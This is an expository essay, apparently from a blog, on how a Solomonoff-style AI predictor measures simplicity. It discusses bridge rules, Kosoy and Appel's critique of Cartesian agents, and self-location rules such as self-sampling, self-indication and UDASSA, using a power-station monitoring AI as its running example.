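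Müller proves from the postulate that regularities tend to last. Consider any computable yes-or-no test that a stream can always go on passing, such as whether at least 90% of its bits so far are 1s. Some computable stream passes the test forever, and by dominance the universal prior gives every opening stretch of that stream at least some fixed probability c. The chance of passing every time is therefore at least c, so the chances of failing at each step, given success up to then, add up to at most ln(1/c). If c is 2^(−100), this sum is at most about 69 over an infinite future, so the chance of failure must shrink towards zero. The theorem also covers grue-like tests that reverse their requirement after N frames, but such a test generally has a smaller c because its description must include N.

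Another theorem applies to any computable rule μ that gives probabilities for the stream. If K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, the observer's own chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). The observer can then predict well by modelling the computation that generates μ, which Müller identifies with what we call the external world. This world has simple laws because its program is short. It also starts in a simple state, so an observer who calculates backwards finds ever simpler conditions and finally something like a Big Bang. A "locator function" serves as a bridge rule by extracting the observer's state from the state of the computation.

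Under certain conditions, different observers also share a world. Suppose Alice's world contains a creature, Bob, whose memory keeps growing. The chances that Alice's world gives to Bob's next state then converge to the chances from Bob's own perspective. If Bob's memory is too short, the two can differ, in which case Alice would be watching what Müller calls a probabilistic zombie.

These results depend on large assumptions. Every observer's state must correspond to a string of bits, and observers never forget, because each state contains all the earlier ones. Müller calls the postulates "deficient" for this reason and hopes to find a version that allows memory loss. The theorem about laws gives only a lower limit on a probability, and Müller does not know whether observations must converge to some computable rule. If known physics takes 16,000 bits, as Hutter guesses, the limit for our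 own laws is below 2^(−16,000). This is higher than the limit for longer laws, but it doesn't show that an observer should have expected to see ours. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which withdraws some stronger statements, describes the theory as an active research program rather than a settled solution.

If Müller were right, the length of a bridge rule would affect what happens to an observer, and simplicity over observations would be the correct measure. But the theory's agreement with known physics is weak evidence for it. Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, notes that whenever physics gives a probability, universal prediction will agree with it after enough observations. It would agree just as well if the physical world were fundamental and observers were only parts of it. The results also concern only the long run.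 The probability of any particular next frame can be almost anything, depending on the choice of universal machine, so the theory makes no definite prediction about the gauge in the next ten minutes.

### An agent outside its world

The agents in standard models of AI have no bodies either. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and her co-author Alexander Appel criticise what they call the Cartesian framework, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. It treats the agent and its environment as separate, with a fixed boundary that only actions and observations can cross. But the AI at the power station is a computer that people built and could alter or unplug, and it obeys the same physics as the gauge. A Cartesian agent can learn how its actions affect its later observations, but its hypotheses cannot represent a change to the agent itself.

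In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove such complaints as theorems. They focus on a variant of AIXI that applies the universal prior to its actions and observations together, so it predicts its own behaviour as well as the world's. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this variant fails to learn some sequences chosen by an adversary. Probably no machine can approximate the agent from below, so the history that the agent and its environment produce together may match none of the agent's hypotheses.

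Kosoy's more basic objection concerns bridge rules. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy observes that physicists call quantum field theory simple and elegant, but you can't read directly from it what an eye will see when the head turns two degrees to the right. The bridge rule that translates fields into pixels is "something monstrous". Kosoy and Appel think it probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Hutter's 111 bits don't contradict this, because they cover only the pointer, and nobody has measured the rule's full length. If Kosoy and Appel are right, the bridge rule makes up most of what the AI has to learn about the laws and its own place among them, which is odd for a method based on the assumption that the truth is simple.

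### A towel over the camera

Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, so that every pixel turns black. No physicist would expect this to alter the fine-structure constant, the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. For a Cartesian agent, though, it takes very few extra bits to say that ordinary physics holds until the first completely black frame and that the constant then takes a new value. The program already computes the pixels, so it can refer to them cheaply. A law of physics that made the same exception would have to describe this particular camera in terms of particles and fields. With illustrative figures, the extra lengths are:

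| Part of the exception | Simplicity over observations | Simplicity over laws |
|---|---|---|
| "Once every pixel is black, switch" | 15 bits | 15 bits |
| New value of the constant | 15 bits | 15 bits |
| Physical description of the camera and its pixels | 0 bits (already in the bridge rule) | 2,000 bits |
| Total | 30 bits | 2,030 bits |

Under simplicity over observations, each such exception has 2^(−30), or about a billionth, of the weight of ordinary physics. There are 2^15 possible new values, so the exceptions together have 2^(−15), or about 1/33,000, of that weight. Under simplicity over laws, they together have 2^(−2,015) of it. As long as the file contains no black frame, these ratios stay the same, because ordinary physics and all the exceptions fit the data equally well.

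Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would be highly uncertain about what follows any event that is simple to sense. With these figures "highly" seems too strong, although 1 in 33,000 is not a negligible risk at a nuclear reactor. Many triggers besides the towel, such as a completely white frame, an exact repeat of the previous frame or frame number 2^30, would each have a small chance of their own. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because on any plausible figures the exception becomes far less probable once it has to identify the camera in physical terms.

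### Dust clouds and origins

Kosoy and Appel also object that, before seeing any data, a Cartesian agent considers itself no more likely to be a robot than a random clump of dust in outer space. A bridge rule has to pick out some piece of matter and specify how to read bits from it, and this takes about as many bits for dust as for a computer.

A little data is enough to correct this mistake. Dust would produce bits that look random, so each predictable bit from the camera halves the weight of the dust hypotheses relative to the true one. Even if they began with 2^100 times its weight, 100 predictable bits would make the odds even, and another 20 would make them a million to one against dust. One camera image could supply that many. (Müller's theory likewise implies that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance fluctuation.) The objection has more force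 as a complaint about wasted knowledge. An AI with access to its own program could dismiss the dust hypotheses before the camera was switched on, because dust doesn't run that program.

A theory can also gain support by explaining why the reasoner exists. The theory of evolution explains why humans exist, and it also helps us predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will lead to resistant bacteria. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy argues that Cartesian agents cannot reason this way because they define everything in terms of their own experiences, so questions about what happened before they existed make no sense to them.

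This seems right for an agent whose hypotheses begin with its first observation. It is less clear for the universal prior, which includes programs that run a whole universe from its beginning. Müller describes an observer who calculates back to times before what she would call her birth. If such a program needs a one-in-a-million accident to produce the AI, the accident adds about 20 bits to the program's input, so an account of the AI's origin that makes its existence likely gains weight. However, a program gets its weight if anything in its world, including dust, can be read as the right stream, whether or not that world contains a machine running the AI's program. The agent can therefore favour theories that explain its data, but it cannot count the existence of an agent like itself as a further fact for them to explain.

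### Whether a thousand extra bits matter

Defenders of the universal prior can reply that a long bridge rule does little harm. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* writes, "A kilobit of improbability requires only a kilobit of data to offset it". A camera that records a million bits a second produces a kilobit every millisecond. If the bridge rule makes the true program 1,000 bits longer, the limit on the AI's total error rises by only about 693.

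However, the data have to distinguish between the hypotheses. Suppose the true hypothesis gives each observed bit a probability only 0.1% higher than its rival does (0.5005 instead of 0.5). Each observation then favors the true hypothesis by about 0.0014 bits, so making up a 1,000-bit deficit takes about 690,000 observations, which is still less than a second of recording. The reply is therefore a good one for an AI that only predicts and whose hypotheses keep disagreeing.

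Kosoy and Appel answer that the amount of data an agent needs can grow much faster than the length of what it has to learn, especially when it learns by acting. Their example is a game in which the agent must enter a password of n digits. Only the right password earns a reward, and the agent can try again after a wrong one. If the digits are binary, the password adds only n bits to the description of the game, but finding it takes about 2^(n−1) tries on average, which is about half a million for 20 digits and more than 10^300 for 1,000.

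The game doesn't violate the limit on prediction errors. An agent that expects each attempt to fail will almost always be right, so its total error stays tiny while it gets no reward. A guarantee about predictions can therefore be of little use to an agent that needs rewards. But the password would be just as hard to find for an agent that measured simplicity over laws. Most bridge rules are also easier to learn than passwords, because every frame carries some information about where the camera is and how it works. The example proves that extra bits can ruin an agent's performance, but not that the bits of a bridge rule do. The point is stronger when applied to computing time, because a real learner that tried programs in order of length would have to try about 2^1,000 times as many to reach one that was 1,000 bits longer.

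Rare but decisive errors are a more serious problem for the reply. Suppose a false hypothesis is 500 bits shorter than the true one and makes the same predictions except when the gauge nears the red line. It starts with 2^500 times the weight, and years of ordinary frames don't reduce this lead. Each time it assigns 99.9% probability to "safe" and the reactor turns out to be in danger, it loses about 10 bits to a true hypothesis that predicted the danger. It could make this mistake about 50 times before the odds were equal, and even one would be unacceptable to the engineers.

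A cautious design could use KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the AI must either predict accurately or admit that it doesn't know. Kosoy and Appel point out that protecting against the worst case would require a very demanding threshold. To guard against a false hypothesis with a 500-bit lead, the AI would have to keep every hypothesis within 500 bits of the leading one and predict only when they all agreed. The towel exceptions take only 30 bits, so they would be among those kept, and the AI would decline to predict the first time anyone covered the lens and again at the first white frame. If the exceptions took 2,030 bits, the threshold would exclude them and the AI could keep predicting.

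## Measuring simplicity over physical laws

Simplicity over laws gives a hypothesis a prior of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its physical laws and starting conditions. The bridge rule adds nothing to L. A separate rule, which the designers fix in advance, gives the probability that the AI is at each place in the world.

Scientists already judge theories in roughly this way. A physicist who compares two theories of gravity does not mark one down because it makes the laboratory harder to locate. Hutter describes the history of astronomy as a series of moves away from the observer. A young child is at the centre of its own world, the ancient astronomers put the Earth there, and Copernicus put the Sun there. Modern cosmology treats the Sun as one star among billions in one galaxy among billions. Astronomers accepted these moves even though each one made it harder to say where we are.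 Inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, implies a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. If it is 10^30 times larger, picking out our part takes about 100 more bits. Cosmologists do not count those bits against inflation, although the extra bits would lower its probability under the universal prior.

The starting conditions may also have a short description. As Müller reports, the cosmologist Max Tegmark argues that the quantum state of the universe at or shortly after the Big Bang had a very short one. A short program could then compute the present state, although one branch of it would still look complex to an observer inside. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* objects that physics may deal with the information apparent to such an observer, not with the length of the program. The objection matters for an AI that has to predict one camera's file.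 If a million quantum events each had two equally likely results, the program for the whole state would not specify which results the camera recorded. Specifying them takes a million bits, which simplicity over laws leaves to the rule for locating the AI.

### Cai and the coloured squares

Hypotheses can divide the same work differently between the laws and the bridge rule. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger, a writer on AI safety, illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai believes that the world is a three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, black or gray, and that fixed laws determine how neighbouring tiles change one another. It takes itself to be the black tile in the centre, which can sense only the four tiles that touch it. But what it perceives is a row of colours, one for each direction:

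| View | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

One hypothesis has a simple bridge rule in which black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. Under this rule, the southern tile must have stayed black throughout, while the northern tile went from white to black and back to white. The laws have to produce these changes, so they are fairly complicated. A second hypothesis has a more complicated bridge rule, so most of the laws can be left out. Both hypotheses fit the four views but predict different later ones.

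Bensinger calls the links between the world and experience "bridge hypotheses" because Cai should be able to revise them like any other belief. If they can be arbitrarily complex, Cai could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If the limit on their complexity is too strict, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

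As an invented example, suppose that two hypotheses of this kind both fit a record of 100 views. In a third, the grid never changes and the bridge rule simply lists the colours. Specifying one of three colours takes about 1.6 bits, so a list of 400 takes 634 bits.

| Hypothesis | Laws and starting shades | Bridge rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bridge | 60 bits | 10 bits | 70 bits |
| Simple physics | 30 bits | 50 bits | 80 bits |
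| Frozen grid | 5 bits | 634 bits | 639 bits |

A prior can count every bit of the bridge rule, count none of them, or replace the count with a fixed rule for locating the agent. Cai's expectations depend on which option its designers choose.

### Counting every bit

Hutter counts every part of what he calls a complete theory of everything, which must specify the starting conditions, the laws, the observer's location, any random noise and the observer's powers of perception. On this count, Cai favours the simple bridge over the simple physics by 1,024 to 1 and can disregard the frozen grid.

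Noise can add more to a theory's length than anything else. If a theory gives the recorded observations a probability P, Hutter adds −log₂ P bits to its length, or one bit for every fair coin flip. He gives the example of a string of binary digits that looks random but is the beginning of π. The theory that the digits are coin flips is very short to state, but each digit adds a bit to its length. A program that computes π takes more bits to write, but the digits add nothing to its length, so its total is shorter once the string is long enough.

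But a prior that counts every bit is almost the same as simplicity over observations. If one program generates a world and a second extracts the camera's file from it, a few more bits of instructions for running the second on the output of the first combine them into a single program that prints the file. Conversely, any program that prints the file can be treated as a "world" containing only that file, with a bridge rule that copies it out. The shortest pair and the shortest single program therefore differ in length by at most a constant.

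We therefore cannot tell from the total length where the laws end and the bridge rule begins. Hutter suggests that one might try to argue that a non-trivial first program in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality. The argument seems weak, because we can move the whole world into the second program while changing the total length by only a few bits, and whether the pair gets longer or shorter may depend on which universal machine we choose.

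### Counting none of them

Ignoring the bridge rule altogether looks closer to what physicists do. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* puts a prior on whole histories of universes and asks which of them a particular observer is in. By Bayes' theorem, each universe that contains the observer has a posterior probability proportional to its prior. This probability doesn't depend on how hard the observer is to find or how many other observers there are.

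For Cai, the frozen grid now beats the simple physics by 2^25 (about 34 million) to one. For the AI at the power station, the winner is a world like Hutter's sequence of all the binary numbers, which contains the camera's file no matter what is in the file.

Without a position, we can't use the sequence to predict anything, because every string of n bits occurs in it with the same frequency, 2^(−n). Of all the places where the camera's file so far occurs, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. The AI would give a probability of one half to every next bit, even after a million frames of a lamp that was always lit. Hutter calls this a theory of nothing. We can't exclude it for describing many universes instead of one, because, as he points out, we could equally read the sequence as a single enormous universe in which everything happens somewhere.

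*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes a similar point about the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. Directions to a book there are as complex as its text. The exception is a library designed to favour certain books, for instance by placing *Hamlet* on an altar. So a world that contains everything can still be informative if some of its contents are easier to locate than others.

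Serious physics has a milder form of the problem. The standard model of particle physics has about 20 constants whose values physicists had to measure. If each takes 30 bits to write down, they add 600 bits to the laws. A theory in which every combination of values occurs in some universe can leave them out. If the length of the bridge rule isn't counted, this theory would get 2^600 times the prior probability of the standard model without predicting anything about the values we will measure. Hutter criticizes Lee Smolin's theory that black holes produce new universes with different properties on these grounds. Hutter thinks the theory has little predictive power until somebody specifies which universe is ours.

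### A fixed rule for locating the agent

The remaining option is to give every world the same total amount of probability to divide among its places. After the AI has seen the file x, the weight of a world w is

weight(w) = 2^(−L(w)) × Σ r(i | w), with one term for each place i in w where the observations so far are x

Here r(i | w) is the probability that the fixed rule assigns to place i in world w. These probabilities add up to 1 in each world, so a world no longer gets full credit just for containing the camera's file somewhere.

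Suppose the rule divides probability among places in Hutter's binary sequence according to how often each string occurs. A file of n bits then has a likelihood of 2^(−n), the same as under fair coin flips. If Hutter's guess about the length of physics is right, the sequence starts with a lead of about 16,000 bits over known physics. Each bit that physics predicts with certainty reduces the lead by one. A camera that records a million such bits a second would erase the lead in about a sixtieth of a second.

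The rule can also cancel what a multiverse saves by not specifying the constants. If it gives every combination of the 20 values an equal share, ours gets 2^(−600), which exactly cancels the saving. A rule that counted only universes with observers would cancel less of it, so the choice of rule affects which physics the AI believes.

In Cai's case, only the centre tile has four neighbours, so a rule that makes Cai equally likely to be any such tile loses no bits. There are six ways to pair three shades with three colours and 24 ways to match four directions to four positions in the row, which gives 144 combinations. If these get equal weight, the simple bridge loses about 7 bits instead of 10. The frozen grid is ruled out, because no pairing can make an unchanging tile change colour. The simple physics is also ruled out if its bridge rule makes the colour depend on direction as well as shade.

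That last result should worry us, because the simple physics might be true. Bensinger warns against building bridge rules into an AI as axioms, since its designers are not certain how its perceptions arise from physics and its hardware may change. For example, someone at the power station might fit a new camera that swaps red and blue. A fixed rule can reasonably assign a probability to the AI being in each place, but the AI still has to learn how states of that place become bits. If it does this by preferring short translations, its measure of simplicity again includes part of the bridge rule. Kosoy's way around this, as described to Filan, is for the agent to search the world for places where its own program is running and take that program's inputs as its observations.

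Some fixed rules bring back the universal prior. Hutter considers a short program that runs all other programs, generating a single world that contains every computable universe. He assumes that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some very large length N. Extra bits after the end of a program change nothing, so a 300-bit program has about 2^(N−300) versions within the limit, and a 310-bit program has about 2^(N−310). The universe with the shorter program is therefore about a thousand times as probable, even though the rule treats all programs alike. Hutter presents this as a proof of Occam's razor under his assumptions, at least for observers who see their whole universe. Whether simplicity over laws avoids simplicity over observations therefore depends on which rule one uses.

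### How far the two measures can disagree

Dominance, the property that made the universal prior attractive, also limits how much worse the universal prior can predict than a predictor based on simplicity over laws. Suppose the fixed rule is computable and takes 2,000 bits to state. The predictor based on laws averages over all worlds, and a program that approximates this average can be only slightly longer than the rule itself. The universal prior therefore includes this predictor with a weight of about 2^(−2,000), and the universal prior's total loss can exceed the predictor's by at most about 2,000 bits on a stream of any length.

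Ebtekar and colleagues prove a tighter limit, showing that the universal prior's extra loss is at most the information that the other predictor's code contains about the stream, plus a constant. Parts of the 2,000-bit rule that are irrelevant to what the camera will record don't raise this limit. It can be small even if the code is infinitely long, for instance because the code includes endless random bits. The simpler limit of 2,000 bits depends on the rule's length, so it gives no limit for an infinitely long rule. Kosoy gives an example of such a rule in the interview with Filan. For AIXI, a hypothesis that used the rule "find where my own program is running" would be infinitely long, because AIXI is uncomputable.

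There is no general limit in the other direction. If the fixed rule gives no probability to the AI's actual location, or to the way its camera actually works, a predictor based on simplicity over laws can keep losing for ever. This would happen to Cai if the colours depended on direction and the rule excluded that. The universal prior is safer in this respect because it excludes no computable bridge rule.

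We can also estimate how long a disagreement lasts when the fixed rule is sound. Suppose the true laws and starting conditions take 16,000 bits and the AI's place is a random draw under the rule. Rathmanner and Hutter's limit on total expected squared error is then about 16,000 × ln 2, or 11,100, for simplicity over laws and 18,000 × ln 2, or 12,500, for the universal prior. Two predictors that are both close to the truth are close to each other, so under these limits their predictions can differ by 0.1 or more on fewer than five million bits on average, or about five seconds of recording.

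The five seconds need not come at the start. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the error that can still occur after some data have arrived, by comparing the probabilities that the true process and the predictor give to the rest of the stream. For a mixture, the remaining error is at most minus the natural logarithm of the true hypothesis's current posterior. Once that posterior reaches one half, at most 0.69 remains. But if the data have not separated the true hypothesis from a rival with a higher prior, its posterior stays low and most of the error may lie ahead. The two measures therefore soon agree about events the camera records often, but they can disagree about the first black frame until somebody covers the lens.

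### Writing the laws by hand

Designers who already know a good deal of physics might write the laws into the AI instead of having it search for them. One proposal uses a program that simulates quantum chemistry, the behaviour of atoms and molecules under quantum mechanics. The AI searches only for a starting state and a bridge rule that together make the simulation reproduce the AI's observations. This could help with safety because people could read the result. The designers wrote the simulation, so they should know what its states mean and could look through them for a diamond or a pressure gauge.

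However, a simulation of atoms can also simulate a computer made of atoms. The search can place such a computer in the starting state, let the hand-written laws run it, and choose a bridge rule that reads predictions from the computer's memory. The computer can use any method that predicts the camera's file, including engineering approximations that don't model individual atoms.

A preference for short descriptions makes this outcome likely. The intended starting state has to describe the power station in enough detail to reproduce the whole file, because the simulation gets no further data once it starts. A kilogram of steel contains about 10^25 atoms. Even a small fraction of a bit per atom would take far more space than describing a computer built from repeated parts, together with a good program. Designers who looked for the gauge in the state would then find unfamiliar circuitry instead.

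In effect, the simulation has become the universal machine, and its starting states the programs. Fixing the laws has changed the language in which the AI measures simplicity, but the AI still looks for the shortest program that prints its observations. The designers could forbid starting states that contain computers, but computation can take many forms, and few of the states that fit the data may use the simulation as intended. Restrictions work better when they make the unwanted solution impossible to express. For example, a convolutional layer in an image-recognition network applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so training cannot make it use different filters in different corners.

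The designers might instead drop the preference for short starting states and treat every state as equally probable. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this fails for a different reason. A uniform prior over all possible states of the universe is the same distribution as heat death, the final equilibrium in which nothing useful can happen. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy cannot decrease, so a belief that starts at maximum entropy stays there. Looking at the gauge does not help, because the AI has to record the reading in memory it knows to be blank, and a uniform prior gives it no reason to think any memory is blank.

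They then give the agent one gigabyte of memory with known contents. It can now make some measurements, but the entropy of its beliefs about the universe never falls more than a gigabyte below that of heat death. This difference is less than 10^(−13) joules per kelvin, far too little to support a belief in anything as large as a reactor. If the camera shows a gauge, the agent will conclude only that the light reaching the lens happened to form that pattern, because this is the weakest conclusion that fits the measurement.

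Wolpert and colleagues propose a prior that is as uncertain as possible about the history of the universe, given coarse information about the Big Bang and the present day. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that we cannot directly observe the state of the universe at either time. They would instead apply universal induction to real observations, which returns to measuring simplicity over observations.

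## How an agent locates itself in the world

Simplicity over laws needs a fixed rule for how likely the AI is to be at each place in a world. Philosophers and cosmologists have proposed several such rules in debates about self-location, the question of which observer one is, and where and when in a world one exists. The rules usually apply to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. Counted this way, the AI at the power station is a new observer-moment with each frame.

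### Three rules

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a reference class, such as all humans or all conscious beings. If a world contains N members of the class and n of them have your evidence, the world's likelihood is n/N.

The self-indication assumption favours worlds with more observers in your situation. It multiplies a world's prior by n, the number of such observers, regardless of how many other observers the world contains. Worlds therefore no longer get equal amounts of probability to divide among their places.

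UDASSA gives each observer-moment a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the pointer to it. The name stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", and the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, treats the universal prior as a theory of what exists and the self-selection assumption as, roughly, a theory of how we come to know it. Carlsmith thinks we can drop the metaphysics, because anyone who predicts observations with the universal prior already has to pick out an observer, and the bits needed to do so count towards the length of the program. On this view, UDASSA simply restates simplicity over observations as a rule for self-location.

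### A small world and a large one

Suppose two worlds have equally short laws and therefore equal priors. The small world has 2^10 observers (1,024) and the large one has 2^30 (about a billion). If exactly one observer in each world has your evidence, self-sampling gives likelihoods of 2^(−10) and 2^(−30), which favours the small world by about a million to one (2^20). Self-indication leaves the odds even, because each world has one observer in your situation.

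If all the observers have your evidence, self-sampling gives that evidence a likelihood of 1 in both worlds and leaves the odds even, while self-indication favours the large world by a million to one.

UDASSA's answer depends on the form of the pointer. If the pointer is an observer's number in a census, it takes about 10 bits in the small world and 30 in the large one. With one matching observer in each world, the weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−30). If all observers match, the total weight is 1 in both worlds, because the small world has 2^10 pointers of 10 bits and the large one has 2^30 pointers of 30 bits. Self-sampling gives the same results.

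The pointer could instead give coordinates in space and time. If the two worlds are the same size, coordinates take the same number of bits in both, however many observers there are. Each matching observer then has the same weight in either world, so a billion have a million times the weight of a thousand, as under self-indication.

| Rule | One observer in each world has your evidence | All observers have your evidence |
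|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 2^20 to 1 for the small world | Even |
| Self-indication | Even | 2^20 to 1 for the large world |
| UDASSA with census numbers | 2^20 to 1 for the small world | Even |
| UDASSA with coordinates | Even | 2^20 to 1 for the large world |

### Doomsday and the Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known difficulty for self-sampling is the Doomsday argument. Suppose that about 100 billion humans have lived so far. If you are equally likely to be any human who will ever live, there is a 99% chance that you are not among the first 1%, which would mean that fewer than about 10 trillion humans will ever live. This makes a long future in which people settle the galaxy very unlikely, without any evidence about wars or asteroids. Similarly, suppose an AI considers it equally likely that its production line will make 2,000 units or two million. If it then learns that it was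 the thousandth unit, the same reasoning would lead it to favour 2,000 by a thousand to one.

In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the physicists Hartle and Srednicki object to this style of reasoning in general. In their best-known example, one theory says that humans are the only intelligent beings in the solar system, and another says that a far larger population lives in Jupiter's atmosphere. As Sean Carroll recounts in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), if the two theories have equal priors and over 99% of observers would be Jovians under the second, self-sampling makes it less than 1% likely that the Jovians exist, without anyone having looked at Jupiter.

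Self-indication removes both problems. If the second theory has H humans and J Jovians, it gains a factor of (J + H)/H for its extra observers and loses the same factor because you are human. Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin make this reply in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), though they call self-indication somewhat controversial. The same cancellation defeats the Doomsday argument, because a longer future contains more people and so starts with a higher prior.

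The Presumptuous Philosopher is a thought experiment that raises an objection to self-indication. Observers in the small world and the large one all have the same evidence so far, and physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the two. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because self-indication already favours the large world by a million to one. Even if the experiment favours the small world by a thousand to one, she still favours the large world by a thousand to one.

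An AI with a simplicity prior faces a worse problem than presumption, because a few extra bits in a program can multiply the number of observers enormously. For example, adding 2^1,000 copies of the AI might lengthen the laws by only 50 bits, a net gain of 950 bits. As programs get longer, the largest number they can specify grows faster than any computable function, so the weights of all the worlds add up to infinity and the AI can't turn them into probabilities. Self-sampling avoids this because n/N is never more than 1. UDASSA also avoids it if no pointer is the beginning of another, since the pointers' weights then add up to at most 1 in each world.

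Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, try to keep the advantages of both assumptions. They narrow the reference class to observers who have exactly the same beliefs about themselves and their surroundings, which avoids having to decide whether Neanderthals are enough like us to count. This also blocks the Doomsday argument, because everyone in the class has the same beliefs about how many people came before. Within a single theory, they weight the probability of each possible universe by the number of such observers it contains. If a theory gives a probability of 1/3 to a universe with one such observer and 2/3 to a universe with two, the probability that you are in the second is 4/5. But they don't give a theory a higher prior for predicting more observers, so their approach doesn't support the philosopher.

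It is hard to decide what counts as one theory. If our small and large worlds are rival theories, the odds stay at one to one when all observers share the evidence. If, under a single theory, a coin flip at the Big Bang determined which of them exists, the odds are a million to one for the large world. A physicist can usually tell a physical coin flip from uncertainty about the laws of physics, but an AI that mixes all programs together may not be able to, because a mixture of two theories is itself a theory.

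### What a pointer costs

Nobody has written a complete pointer, but we can estimate how long one would be. The observable universe contains about 10^185 Planck volumes, cubes with sides of 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres, and is about 10^61 Planck times old. Picking out one volume takes 615 bits and one Planck time takes 203, for a total of roughly 800 bits in a classical universe. Hutter's figure of 111 bits is much lower because he numbers only stars, planets and people. His pointer works only if the program can recognise these things in the raw output of the physics, and the 111 bits don't include instructions for that.

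These lengths help determine which UDASSA row of the table applies, because the universal prior adds up both kinds of pointer and the shorter kind dominates the sum. In a world with 2^30 observers, a census number takes 30 bits plus the bits needed to define an observer. If the definition takes less than about 790 bits, or about a hundred bytes, the census pointer is shorter and the results resemble self-sampling. If it takes more, the coordinates are shorter and the results resemble self-indication. I would be surprised if anyone could define an observer in terms of particles and fields in a hundred bytes, but which pointer is shorter depends on the universal machine.

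Quantum branching adds far more than the 800 bits, because a pointer also has to specify which results the AI recorded. A Geiger counter that supplied one random bit a second would add 10^8 bits in a little over three years. But this hardly affects comparisons between hypotheses, because any rival that can't predict the clicks has to list them too.

### Observers who are easy to find

UDASSA's most difficult problem is that it favours observers near conspicuous objects. A pointer can specify an observer's position relative to a landmark, such as the most massive black hole, instead of the edge of the map. A sphere with a radius of one light-hour contains about 10^141 Planck volumes, so specifying a position inside it takes about 470 bits, compared with 615 for a position on the whole map. If the landmark takes 100 bits to describe, the pointer is 45 bits shorter, and an observer near the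 landmark has about 35 trillion times the weight of an identical observer elsewhere.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended UDASSA in 2011, accepts that it has effects of this kind. He expects most landmarks to matter little, because describing a landmark such as a supermassive black hole itself takes some complexity. In the example, the advantage disappears once that description takes more than 145 bits. His argument gives a reason to expect fewer such cases, but it does not explain why you should be more likely to be an observer who is easy to describe.

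Carlsmith calls the effect "soul magnetism". He imagines identical people in numbered white rooms, with the room number as the pointer. In the code he uses, each extra binary digit in the room number divides that room's weight by three, so you are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. If there are only rooms 1 and 2, you are three times as likely to be in room 1. By these odds, a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 is worth $5 on average, so you should accept it. But both people reason this way and accept, and together they always lose $40.

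He also gives reasons to put up with this. Suppose a coin flip determines whether there are a million rooms or infinitely many. Under self-indication, you become certain that there are infinitely many, but then you can't divide your probability equally among them. Under UDASSA, the rooms numbered above a million have so little weight that the odds stay close to even. The low weight of high-numbered rooms also limits the presumptuous philosopher's confidence in theories with more observers, and UDASSA doesn't require deciding exactly how many observers there are in borderline cases. However, these benefits come from the same unequal weighting that loses the bets. A milder penalty on high room numbers would treat people more equally but bring back more of the presumption.

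Carlsmith's more basic complaint is that we hardly ever know what UDASSA implies. In another of his cases, God creates ten people if a coin lands heads and ninety if it lands tails, in rooms with prime numbers, hats and singing pigeons. Self-indication gives heads a probability of 1/10, and self-sampling gives it 1/2. To apply UDASSA, we would have to know whether the shortest pointer refers to primes, hats or pigeons. Carlsmith also doubts that the shortest programs divide neatly into a world and a pointer. If they do, he wonders why the pointer doesn't pick out something simpler than an observer, such as a quark.

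The same problem arises for copies of an AI. Christiano considers a computer two atoms thick that can be split into two working computers, each one atom thick. He wants splitting to make no difference, so he counts the thick computer twice, once for each layer that a pointer could pick out. Dai asks whether an AI should then be indifferent between moving to a thin computer and letting a coin flip decide whether to shut it down. But thickness is almost irrelevant if the pointer tracks the computer as a single object instead of picking out its atoms. Carlsmith concludes that we are close to clueless about what UDASSA implies, which seems right to me. Our cluelessness is a serious defect in a rule that designers would have to choose in advance.

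### Why Dai gave it up

Dai abandoned UDASSA for a different reason. In a thought experiment from 2007, reposted in *udt2 and against ud assa*, a mad scientist uploads you to a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. All the copies then guess whether the die landed on 0, and he supports your family if the guess is right. Because the copies are identical, they all give the same answer.

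If every copy counts equally, the probability that the die landed on 0 is 91/(91 + 9), or 0.91. Yet Dai would guess "not 0", because that answer supports the family in nine cases out of ten and the number of copies makes no difference to the family.

One commenter replies that 0.91 can still be the right probability if you remember that the family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. This keeps the probability at 0.91, but you then need a further calculation to decide what to do. Another commenter thinks the universal prior would give 0.1, because specifying which copy you are takes extra bits. That reply assumes census pointers.

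The distinction would matter at the power station. Suppose the control system starts 90 backup copies of the AI whenever a fault occurs, and faults occur in a tenth of emergency drills. A copy that can't yet see the gauge might report a 91% chance of a fault. The engineers make one decision per drill, however many copies are running, so they need the 10% figure.

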